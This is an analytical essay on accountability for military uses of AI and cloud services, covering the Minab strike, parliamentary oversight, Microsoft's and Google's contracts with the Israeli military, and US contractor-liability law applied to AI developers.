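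The investigation has identified decisions made by specific people, though the public knows of them only through leaks. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school before the strike, partly because few staff remained and partly because planners had left them out. Such a review was not mandatory and might have missed the error. But the cuts were Hegseth's policy, so he can't attribute them to an analyst or to Palantir. He also has a lot of influence over when the investigation's report is released.

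### What legislatures are allowed to see

Congress is the obvious body to question Hegseth, and other democracies have committees meant to do similar work. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) examined six intelligence or defence committees, one each from Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. They asked whether each could lawfully be told, within 72 hours of authorisation, that the state was deploying an autonomous cyber weapon. They read the relevant laws and scored each committee on its access to secret material, power to compel evidence, ability to meet in private, right to publish findings, and remit over AI and cyber operations.

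Five of the six oversight bodies have some legal claim to secret information, but the same laws often keep particular operations out of reach. Australia's committee may not review particular operations, whether past, present or planned. Britain's may review one only if the committee and the prime minister agree that it is not part of an ongoing operation, so the prime minister can block scrutiny of the government. France withholds information about ongoing operations and the instructions behind them. Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one of the six, the American intelligence committees, could lawfully receive the notice, and only for covert action, not for ordinary military operations.

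They scored the laws themselves, without independent coders, and checked the results by having a language model score the same bodies in three separate runs. The model's scores matched theirs exactly in only 53% of cases, although those scores also showed just one body able to receive the notice. This check is rather weak, particularly since the runs could share the same mistakes. The study also covers cyber weapons that act without approval for each attack, whereas people approved the missiles at Minab. And it measures what the law permits, which may differ a lot from what a determined committee can extract.

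Malik and colleagues identify an odd gap in American law that bears on AI. The Pentagon must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, a category built around killing or capturing specific people, but it only has to brief Congress on offensive cyber operations once a quarter. The timing depends on the kind of operation, not on how much of it a machine carried out. As they describe the rule, even a 48-hour notice would not have to include the name of the AI model the planners used. Congress could learn promptly of a raid like the one on Maduro and still have to read in a newspaper that Claude was involved.

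The Minab strike was over in minutes, so secrecy about ongoing operations is not the main obstacle to accountability for it. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, according to UNDEF, Argentina's defence university, in *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*. In May Admiral Cooper assured Congress that he was committed to transparency. In the summer Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on both the armed services and intelligence committees, complained that Congress still had too little information. On 8 October more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth again. As members of the minority party, they can't issue subpoenas. They could question Palantir and Anthropic instead, though Trump has told contractors to involve the White House before they answer.

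Voters have imposed some consequence for the war. O'Connor reported that Trump and his vice president both acknowledged it had probably contributed to Republican defeats in November. But people voted on the war as a whole, including the blocked Strait of Hormuz, and without the findings on Minab.

Both chambers of Congress had begun trying to force the report's release before the election. The Senate's draft defence bill would compel the release of this report and those on other cases of civilian harm. A provision by Representative Sara Jacobs in the House version would make the Pentagon send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. In October the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on, so under the House wording it could obey the law and still choose when the 30 days begin.

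## Microsoft, Google and the Israeli military

Once the Pentagon put Claude on its own networks, Anthropic couldn't see what officers did with it or switch it off. Microsoft had much more control over what it sold to the Israeli military, which kept large amounts of data on computers that Microsoft owned and ran. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence of harm, and four months later it cut off some of an Israeli intelligence unit's services. Google reportedly signed a contract in 2021 that forbids it from cutting off Israeli agencies even if they break Google's rules.

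### Microsoft's first review

During the war in Gaza, employees and journalists asked whether the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, to harm people there. On 15 May Microsoft (2025) replied that its internal reviewers and an outside firm it hired had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents, and found no evidence of such harm or of any breach of Microsoft's terms by Israel's defence ministry. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported that this statement was apparently the first in which Microsoft acknowledged selling advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war.

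Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. It also could not see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. Its finding of "no evidence" therefore covered only the places where it could look. But neither limit applied to the archive that journalists described three months later, because it was in Microsoft's own data centres.

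Microsoft had also shown that it could examine particular uses when it wanted to. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it gave the Israeli government emergency help in rescuing hostages, approving some requests and refusing others, presumably after asking what each was for.

### The archive of Palestinian calls

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the American NSA. On 6 August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the news site Local Call and the Guardian, described how the unit had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. Before the move, the unit could store only the calls of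 tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several also said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it searched the archive for one.

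What Microsoft knew is more disputed. In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. According to the Guardian, the unit told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70% of its data there, including top-secret material. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit daily. The leaked documents apparently do not specify the project's ultimate purpose, but an intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary heard about full servers and audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

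Microsoft replied that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians, that the meeting had been about cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended for only ten minutes. It had told the Guardian that it had "no information" about the kind of data the military planned to store, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*. That could be true of head office even if staff in Israel had guessed. But when an agency that intercepts communications asks a supplier to store most of its data, the supplier can suspect that the data includes intercepted communications without looking at it. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is not negligent, and judging by the leaked documents, Microsoft had good reason to ask more questions in 2021.

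The Israeli military said that it worked with companies under "legally supervised agreements" and acted in accordance with international law. After publication, it denied that Microsoft was helping or had ever helped it store or process data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it supplied the defence ministry with cloud services.

### How Microsoft changed its answer

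On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Six weeks later the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported parts of the Guardian's reporting. The evidence included information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit within the ministry.

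Smith wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and that, like every company, it decides what to offer its customers. He based the decision on Microsoft's own principles and terms of service and did not attribute it to any government, so anyone who disagreed with it knew that Microsoft was responsible.

Microsoft had no better view of its customer's data in September than in May. The company and Covington worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, much of which must have existed in May, and did not open the ministry's files. But by September the Guardian had told them where to look. Smith thanked the newspaper and noted that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not access. The newspaper's allegation was also easier to test. The May statement had concentrated on whether anyone had used Azure to target or harm people, which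 an invoice is unlikely to reveal, but a very large volume of stored data is at least consistent with mass surveillance, which Microsoft's terms forbid.

Microsoft has a good reason not to read customers' files. Hospitals and banks also use Azure, and few would stay if Microsoft's staff could open their records whenever a newspaper made an accusation. But Microsoft found a way to investigate without reading the files. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, it gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms when using the disabled services. This made the ministry, which knew what was in the files, responsible for explaining its use. Microsoft could have asked for such an explanation years earlier.

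With this method, the investigation did not establish exactly what the military had stored or how it had used the data, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out. Microsoft has neither confirmed nor refuted the claim that intelligence officers used the calls to plan air strikes.

Microsoft deserves some credit for withdrawing its own support, but the cut-off may not have interrupted the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted, according to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither the military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's questions about the plan.

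Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026 after an internal investigation, and several managers responsible for governance reportedly left too. According to The Decoder, the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that the investigation had examined whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Microsoft left all of this out of its June summary, so outsiders cannot tell whether Haimovich had concealed something or was taking the blame for a project that Nadella had backed.

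The summary does include five planned improvements, such as stricter human rights checks before national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) highlights another, a review of how the company oversees employees with security clearances from foreign governments. An engineer with an Israeli clearance might learn what a unit is storing but have no legal right to tell a manager in the United States. If Microsoft's executives staff a project entirely with such people, they will cause their own ignorance of what the project is for.

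### What Microsoft kept supplying

Microsoft still provides the ministry with software, professional services, cloud computing and AI, including translation, and continues its cybersecurity work for Israel. It has not published a list of the subscriptions it disabled. Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide*, citing Middle East Eye, reports that the ministry signed a contract in 2024 for software licences worth about 464 million shekels, running until 2027. The budget documents behind the report do not specify which software or which parts of the military the contract covers.

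Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the September decision but asked Microsoft to investigate all its contracts with Israel. The company could reasonably answer that its terms prohibit certain uses, not certain customers, and that spreadsheet software contributes very little to an air strike. Translation is a harder case because, although an official can use it on a trade agreement, the military reportedly also used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls. If Microsoft cut off those tools for one unit but let another buy them, it would need to explain how it checks the second unit's use. It would also find it hard to claim, after September 2025, that it did not foresee the risk.

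### The terms of Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to public bodies there. The contract bars both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government entities, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

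Leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry, including a finalised version of the contract, suggest that the companies gave up even more. According to +972's report on the documents, republished by The Wire, the companies may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. This covers use by security services and military units, according to Guardian text carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. +972 also reported that the companies must secretly alert Israel when a foreign court has obtained its data and forbidden them to disclose this. If they cannot lawfully indicate which country is involved, they must pay Israel 100,000 shekels within 24 hours, The Jerusalem Post reported. Both companies deny evading any legal obligations, but that denial does not address whether they can suspend a customer that breaks their rules.

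Google had reason to expect trouble when it signed. Israel wanted these terms because it anticipated legal challenges over its use of the technology in the occupied West Bank and Gaza. Its insistence on keeping the service even if it broke the rules was a warning that it might break them. The Intercept reported in May 2025, citing a confidential internal document, that Google knew before signing that it could not fully monitor or prevent harmful uses. Consultants had also advised Google to withhold machine-learning tools from the Israeli military.

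Google has repeatedly said in public that its work with Israel is "not directed at" highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. That may well be true of most of what it supplies, but the phrase describes the purpose of the work, and a military unit could still use the service. If the contract prevents Google from refusing particular agencies, the company cannot guarantee that intelligence officers will not use it.

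The general description of Nimbus does little to establish how the military uses it, as Amazon's part of the project shows. According to a Guardian investigation published on 16 November and summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* (2026), a military department called Rolling Stone moved 3.5 million photographs to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024, after telling Amazon that it intended to use its Rekognition service for facial recognition. Soldiers compared the photographs with those they took of displaced people at checkpoints in Gaza. The Insider's *Израильская армия загрузила в облако Amazon 3,5 млн фотографий палестинцев* reports that the department had begun moving large amounts of data to an isolated part of Amazon's cloud in 2023, and that a participant said the plan was to transfer all its secret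 intelligence. The military refused to comment on cooperation connected with "operational needs".

None of this shows that Google hosted anything similar, but it does show that Israel used Nimbus for classified military work. Amazon replied that it does not see what customers store in its cloud, but that is irrelevant if the customer had already told Amazon about the facial recognition.

Google claims to know more about its customers. A spokesperson said in October that the company consistently monitors public-sector contracts for compliance with its usage policy and AI principles, according to Ynet's *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה*. But if the leaked terms are accurate, Google could find a serious breach in Israel and have no right to suspend the service. It could still protest privately or decline to renew, but it has not said publicly what it would do.

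Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, resigned in October partly over Nimbus. She had been working to reduce energy use in electricity grids, and told Breese that she now thought of this as "building the nice face of the devil". Other DeepMind staff have left over the company's military work, which also includes a contract with the Pentagon. Their departures put some pressure on Google but cannot force it to publish the Nimbus contract.

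### Can a company plead a lack of control that it agreed to?

Google's inability to suspend Israeli agencies would be a good excuse if Israel had imposed it by law after the contract was signed, but Google accepted it in return for payment. Its position is similar to that of a landlord who lets a warehouse on terms that forbid him to enter it or evict the tenant. The landlord isn't responsible for everything stored there, but if the tenant wanted those terms in case the police objected to the contents, he can't expect much sympathy when he later says he is unable to act.

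The strongest argument for the clause is that no government can safely move its records to a foreign company's computers if the company may cut it off at any moment. Nimbus serves civilian ministries as well as soldiers. Businesses outside the United States lost Fable overnight in June 2026, and Israel wanted a guarantee against that kind of cutoff. This risk justifies long notice periods and protection for civilian services, but not a promise to keep serving a military unit that has broken the supplier's rules on human rights. Google could have asked to exclude the military, or to have the right to suspend a unit once an independent arbitrator had confirmed a breach.

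Israel might have refused and chosen another bidder. Breached.company claims that Microsoft lost the Nimbus contract because it would not accept some of these terms, but the site misdates the Unit 8200 investigation by about a year, so this is weak evidence. If the claim is right, a large technology company could turn down the terms without serious harm to its business.

"Cannot" is also too strong a word for a contractual promise, because Google would still have the technical means to suspend a service. It could then face a claim for damages, or an Israeli court order to restore the service. That might be very expensive, and a company should not break contracts lightly.

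None of this makes Google responsible for everything Israeli agencies have done since 2021. It could not have foreseen the scale of the war that began two years later. A company that learns of an abuse, can stop it at once and chooses not to has less excuse than one that took a risk and lost control of the outcome. But if we judge companies only by what they could do when the harm occurred, a company that had already given up its power to intervene will look better than one that kept it and hesitated. Microsoft has faced more pressure than its Nimbus rivals, partly because it had no comparable contract to point to. Critics should therefore judge Google mainly on its decision to sign.

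### The UN Guiding Principles

Critics of both companies often rely on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Harvard political scientist John Ruggie drafted and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, states should protect people from abuses by companies, and companies should respect human rights whether or not the state protects them. The Israeli military's assurance that it follows international law therefore doesn't relieve Microsoft or Google of the duty to check for themselves.

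The Principles are not binding, and nobody can sue a company simply for ignoring them. But Microsoft says its human rights programme aligns with them, so critics can fairly hold it to them. What a company should do under the Principles depends on how closely it is connected to the harm.

| The company's connection | Example | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A cloud company reads its customers' private messages and sells them | Stop, and provide a remedy |
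| It contributes to the harm | It designs an archive for a police force that it knows will spy on dissidents | Stop its own part, use its leverage to reduce the rest, and help to provide a remedy |
| It is only linked to the harm through its products or services | The police secretly set up the same archive on an ordinary cloud account | Use its leverage, try to increase it if necessary, and consider leaving |

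If the reporting is right, Microsoft was at least linked to the surveillance through Azure, though nobody claims that it recorded the calls. It is harder to decide whether Microsoft also contributed. Ruggie later wrote that this depends on how far a company enabled the harm, whether it should have known, and how well it responded. Microsoft's engineers reportedly helped build a customised system for an intelligence agency whose data they had reason to wonder about, which suggests that Microsoft contributed. Its response in September 2025 counts in its favour, although it came years after the work began.

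In its June summary, Microsoft said its human rights assessments cover harms it might "cause, contribute to, or be directly linked with", but it did not specify which of these applied to Unit 8200. This matters because a company that has contributed to a harm should help remedy it. The summary includes plans for better contracts, training and reporting, but no remedy for the Palestinians whose calls were in the archive.

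Less is known about how the Israeli military has used Google's services, so it would be premature to say that Google has contributed to a particular abuse. The case against Google would rest on the contract, in which it promised to keep serving agencies that broke its rules. That promise removed one of the agencies' main reasons to follow the rules.

In the Principles, leverage means the ability to change the conduct of whoever is causing the harm. Microsoft could easily withdraw from Unit 8200, but by September 2025 it had little leverage over the surveillance, because the unit had apparently found somewhere else to store the recordings. It probably had more in 2021, when Sariel reportedly approached Microsoft because military servers were too small for what he wanted to store, although one source thought that buying more servers would have been cheaper. Microsoft could have insisted then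 that the unit store no mass recordings of civilians and that head office staff be allowed to ask what it was storing.

A company without enough leverage should try to gain some, for example by acting with others in its industry. The Nimbus terms make this harder. A supplier's threat to cut off a customer for mass surveillance is much weaker when two competitors have promised never to do so. Google and Amazon therefore reduced Microsoft's leverage as well as their own.

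Under the Principles, a company that fails to change a customer's behaviour should consider how severe the abuse is and whether leaving would itself harm people, as cutting off a hospital's access to its records would, before deciding whether to leave. Microsoft's decision to disable some services and keep others can fit this approach. But a company that stays should be able to show what it is still doing to reduce the harm, and should accept the damage to its reputation if those efforts are not enough. Globes reported that the ministry wanted to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026, on a smaller scale because it had moved much of its computing to Amazon and Google. A renewal would give Microsoft a chance to negotiate better terms, though with less leverage than before.

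When local law conflicts with human rights, a company should obey the law but respect those rights as far as it can. Google cannot easily use this provision to defend its contract's ban on suspending services, because it chose to sign the contract and Israel did not impose it by law. Microsoft has a more genuine conflict over security clearances. It cannot tell an Israeli engineer to reveal secrets to head office, but it can decline projects that nobody outside Israel is allowed to understand.

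Some states have turned parts of these standards into law. In 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned internally that France and Germany required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and that this might lead to orders restricting services to Israel. Microsoft kept much of the military's data in Europe, where such an order could have affected it. According to Globes, Google and Amazon built data centres in Israel specifically to keep government and security data away from foreign regulators. Legal risk, as well as Microsoft's principles, may therefore have influenced its September decision.

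Elsewhere, accountability depends on people with fairly little power. In July 2025, 59 Microsoft shareholders proposed that the company publish an assessment of how well it detects customers' misuse of its technology, according to their briefing, *Risky Business* (2025). Together they held a little over $80 million in shares, a tiny fraction of the company. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, argues that when engineers, officers and politicians all share responsibility for a military AI system, sharing it becomes "a mechanism of evasion". Microsoft's withdrawal is a partial counterexample, since Smith put his name to it and gave reasons, though he gave them to Microsoft's employees. A Palestinian who wanted to question him about the years before the withdrawal would need a court willing to hear the case.

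## When US law lets a contractor say it followed government instructions

Over decades, US courts have developed rules for when a company can defeat a lawsuit by showing that it followed government instructions. The main cases concern a helicopter, an air base and a prison in Iraq, but a developer sued over a military use of its model would have to rely on the same rules. They cover only legal liability, so a company can win in court and still be responsible for what happened.

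### The helicopter hatch

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer under state law, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, because water pressure could hold an outward-opening hatch shut. But the government's contract required an outward-opening hatch, so the manufacturer could not both follow it and meet the duty the father said it owed.

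The Supreme Court established the modern contractor defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). The defence shields a supplier from some suits over what the government specified or directed. No statute provided for it, so the Court reasoned from the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for many wrongs by its employees but keeps it immune for "discretionary" decisions (roughly, judgements of policy). Choosing a helicopter design is such a decision because it involves trading safety against military performance. If people could sue the manufacturer over the same choice, suppliers would raise their prices to cover the risk, and the government would end up paying for a decision over which it is immune from suit.

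A supplier can use the defence against a claim about a defective design only if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The third condition removes an incentive to keep quiet about a danger. A warning might lose the manufacturer the sale, and without this condition the firm could stay silent and still be protected.

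Many products fall outside the defence, as the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) confirmed. A supplier generally gets no protection for a stock product, or for a defect that the specifications didn't address. *Boyle* gives the example of an air conditioner. If the government specifies only how much cooling it wants, the manufacturer can provide that and still include any safety feature that state law requires.

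Most government purchases of AI probably resemble the air conditioner more than the hatch, because an agency that buys the ordinary commercial version of a chatbot has specified almost nothing about how it behaves. An "any lawful use" clause does little to help a developer defend its design, because the developer would have to show that the Pentagon chose the design as well as the use.

### The bomb at Bagram

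On Veterans Day in 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, was walking towards a five-kilometre race at Bagram Airfield, then the largest American base in Afghanistan. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, tried to question him, Nayeb detonated a suicide vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17. Hencely probably prevented a much worse attack, but his brain injuries left him permanently disabled.

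Nayeb worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor that provided logistics there. The military was partly responsible for his presence. Under its "Afghan First" policy, contractors had to hire as many Afghans as possible, and officials approved Nayeb although they knew he had been involved with the Taliban. But Fluor had agreed to supervise workers like him and was supposed to escort him and keep him in constant view whenever he left his work site. Instead, it relied on another Afghan employee to sign him out at the end of his shift. Nayeb built the bomb on the base with borrowed tools that he did not need for his job. On the day of the attack, nobody noticed for nearly an hour that he was missing. Army investigators found Fluor primarily responsible.

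Hencely could not sue the government, so he sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. Two lower courts stopped the case under "battlefield preemption", a rule by which federal law displaces state law. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers South Carolina, held that nobody could bring such a claim in wartime against a contractor working under military command as part of combat activities. It applied the rule even though Fluor had allegedly disobeyed the military.

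On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court rejected this rule by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that no statute or constitutional provision barred the suit, and that Boyle protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct the victim complains about. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but nobody had ordered or authorised it to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Fluor could have obeyed both the Army's instructions and South Carolina law. Thomas also noted that the Defense Department had warned contractors in 2008 not to expect the government's sovereign status to shield them from accountability for their own actions.

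The justices sent the case back to the lower courts, where Hencely still has to prove negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that the ruling also ended similar rules in other federal appeals courts, including the one in Washington, D.C.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. He argued that the Constitution gives the conduct of war to the federal government alone, so state negligence law should not apply to security at a base under regular attack. He also worried that a jury could judge a policy that officials had adopted to stabilise Afghanistan. Fluor had said it would blame the military, so its lawyers would probably question commanders about why they had cleared a former Taliban member, and might demand sensitive documents. Finally, Alito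 feared that contractors would start weighing a commander's instructions against what a jury might think of those instructions years later.

Alito is right that a trial can't neatly separate Fluor's supervision from the military's decision to let Nayeb in. But barring the suit would have protected Fluor from a claim about duties that the Army found Fluor had neglected. Contractors would then have had less reason to follow the Army's instructions, which would have weakened the military authority that barring the suit was meant to defend.

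After the ruling, AI developers can no longer rely on the simplest argument, that their model was part of a war. Working under military command would not protect a developer that promised the Pentagon a certain level of testing and then did not do it.

### Doing exactly what the government asked

Contractors that provide services often rely on an older case, Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction (1940). A company's work building dikes on the Missouri River for the government had washed away part of a landowner's property. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for work the government authorised, if the government had the legal power to authorise it and the contractor did not exceed that authorisation.

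The proviso about legal power puts any company that obeys a legally doubtful order at risk. In 1804 the Court held a naval captain named Little liable for seizing a Danish ship during an undeclared war with France. He had acted on the Navy secretary's orders and with "pure intention", but the orders went further than Congress had allowed. Alito mentions in his dissent that Congress often passed special bills to repay officers in this position, and apparently did so for Little. So the state ended up bearing his liability, but only because Congress chose to pay.

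Contractors have also claimed that Yearsley spares them from being sued at all. GEO Group, a private prison company, made this argument about its immigration detention centre in Aurora, Colorado. Detainees sued in 2014, alleging that GEO made them clean without pay and paid them $1 a day for other jobs (Newsday, 2026). The trial judge found that the federal immigration agency had not explicitly required these policies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*. GEO wanted to appeal against that finding before any trial.

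On 25 February 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously held that contractors cannot immediately appeal when a court denies them protection under Yearsley. Yearsley "provides a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit", Justice Elena Kagan wrote, in a passage quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026). Immunity from suit can end a case early, but a company with only a defence may have to hand over documents and let its managers testify, even if it eventually wins. Sacilotto, Walsh and Obermeier (2026), in *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation*, ask how this reasoning might apply to Boyle. If it does apply, a developer that blames the Pentagon's specifications may have to go to trial over what they were.

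### Borrowed interrogators at Abu Ghraib

A company can also argue that the government had in effect become its workers' employer. Under the "borrowed servant" doctrine, a firm that lends out a worker may avoid liability for the worker's wrongs if the borrower controlled the work. The military contractor CACI used this defence when it was sued by three Iraqis whom American soldiers had abused at Abu Ghraib prison in 2003.

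The military was short of interrogators and had hired some from CACI. The three men claimed that these interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" detainees for questioning, but not that CACI's staff had physically abused them. CACI had strong documentary evidence. An order under its contract put the interrogators under the direction and control of the military chain of command, and an organisation chart placed them in teams that reported to officers.

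The men's lawyers relied on what had happened in practice. CACI's site manager had reviewed the interrogators' qualifications, watched several interrogations and read some of the plans for them. He testified that he would have stopped any physical abuse he saw, because quality control was part of his job. One interrogator said the manager reported mainly to a CACI employee in Virginia.

During deliberations, the jurors asked whether "control" meant full control or some control. The judge told them to decide whether the Army alone, or both the Army and CACI, had the power to control the interrogation work. They rejected CACI's defence and in November 2024 awarded the men $42 million. On 12 March 2026, the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*. It also denied CACI Yearsley protection because the company had not shown that the government authorised the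 specific conduct at issue.

The trial somewhat eases Alito's fears about secrecy. The government withheld the interrogators' identities and some records, so several witnesses testified by telephone under pseudonyms. Jurors could not see these witnesses' faces, which disadvantaged CACI, but the appeals court still considered the trial fair.

The $42 million verdict no longer stands. On 28 August the Fourth Circuit vacated its March opinion and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case, because the Supreme Court had ruled in Cisco v. Doe that judges may not create new human rights claims under the Alien Tort Statute, the 1789 law the men sued under. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains that the men had tried to save their case by comparing CACI to pirates, since the statute may still cover piracy. The judges did not find that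 CACI had merely followed instructions, but their earlier reasoning about control no longer binds other courts.

The men were also unlucky in their timing, because they had dropped their state-law claims years before the Supreme Court rejected the battlefield rule. The appeals court in Washington had used that rule in 2009 to dismiss other Abu Ghraib detainees' state-law claims. One survivor said that pursuing accountability for 18 years had itself been "a big thing", according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026).

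A developer that sends engineers to work inside a military headquarters could face the same argument about control. The contract may put the engineers under an officer's direction, but if the company still reviews their work and decides what they may tell the military, a jury could find that the company and the military both controlled them.

### Protection by statute

Congress can give contractors far more protection than judges have. It made the United States the defendant in place of companies that carried out atomic weapons tests. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to Hencely by restoring something like the battlefield rule, protecting only contractors that followed specific commands, or stopping contractors from benefiting from the government's immunity for combat.

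The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives companies unusually broad protection from liability. A company is not liable for damages or penalties for anything resulting "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

A firm that the government compels may therefore be better protected than one that volunteers. Hegseth threatened to use this Act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. If he had, and the unrestricted model had contributed to a disaster, Anthropic could have argued that the Act protected it even if it didn't meet the three conditions in Boyle. OpenAI signed its contract willingly, so it would have to rely on rules made by judges. This difference is fair up to a point, since a firm that couldn't refuse has a better excuse. But it also gives a willing firm a reason to quietly ask officials for an order,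 and outsiders might then mistake an agreement for compulsion.

Companies have mostly used the Defense Production Act's liability shield to excuse broken contracts, such as late deliveries to civilian customers, and it is less clear how far it covers injury claims. The shield applies only to orders under the Act, so it would not have protected Anthropic from claims by customers who lost access to Fable because of export controls. It also does not require the government to repay a company that settles. Two companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under the Act for American forces in Vietnam later paid to settle veterans' claims. In Hercules v. United States (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse them.

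Judges have sometimes treated a government request almost like an order. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that informal military requests could excuse McDonnell Douglas for delivering airliners late during the Vietnam War. Officials could have issued formal orders if the company had refused, and the judges thought it unrealistic to require them to do so.

Congress can also protect a company after it has acted. Following the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some communications without warrants, and telephone companies helped. Their customers filed dozens of lawsuits. In 2008 Congress told judges to dismiss such a suit if the attorney general certified that the company fell into one of several categories. One category covered companies that had received a written request stating that the president had authorised the programme and that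 officials had determined it was lawful. An appeals court upheld the law in 2011.

This law gave immunity to companies that had complied with requests. The former chief executive of Qwest, another telephone company, said the company had refused to hand over customers' call records because it doubted that the request was legal. Qwest's caution gave it no lasting legal advantage over its competitors. A developer might conclude that Congress will protect it for helping with legally doubtful surveillance if enough large companies take part. Relying on this would be risky, because the telephone companies spent more than two years in court before they got immunity.

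### A model with fewer refusals

Suppose the Pentagon pays a developer for a version of its model that refuses fewer requests, something it reportedly once asked OpenAI for. Analysts use the model to identify buildings from satellite images and intelligence files. The ordinary version declines to label a building if the newest image is several years old. The new version labels a building as a barracks, although it became a clinic six years ago, and an officer orders a strike. An American nurse at the clinic loses a leg and sues the developer in her home state.

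If the contract asked only for "minimal" refusals, the developer is like the air-conditioner manufacturer. It could have removed other refusals and kept the one that would have saved the clinic, so it fails the first condition. If the contract expressly required the model to label buildings from old images, the case looks more like the helicopter hatch, because the nurse is suing over something the government demanded. An official must also have properly considered the feature. In a 1989 case about a submarine's diving chamber, a federal appeals court held that the government does not approve a design merely by rubber-stamping it.

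Such precise specifications are hard to write for a language model, because developers shape most of its behaviour through training and then test the result. Training the model to label old images might also make it less likely to mention that a file is out of date, a side effect no specification covered. A good lawyer for the nurse would therefore focus on the missing warning and say little about the missing refusal.

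The developer would also have to prove that the model conformed to the specifications. Conformity is easy to check for a hatch, but a specification for a model may well be a score, such as identifying at least 97 of every 100 buildings correctly in an agreed test. A model can pass that test and still be wrong about the clinic. The developer would argue that the government had accepted three errors in every 100 buildings. The nurse could reply that it had accepted occasional mistakes, not a model that fails whenever a building has changed use. Her argument would be stronger if the test had included no such buildings. If the developer had updated the model after the test, it would need to show that the new version conformed too.

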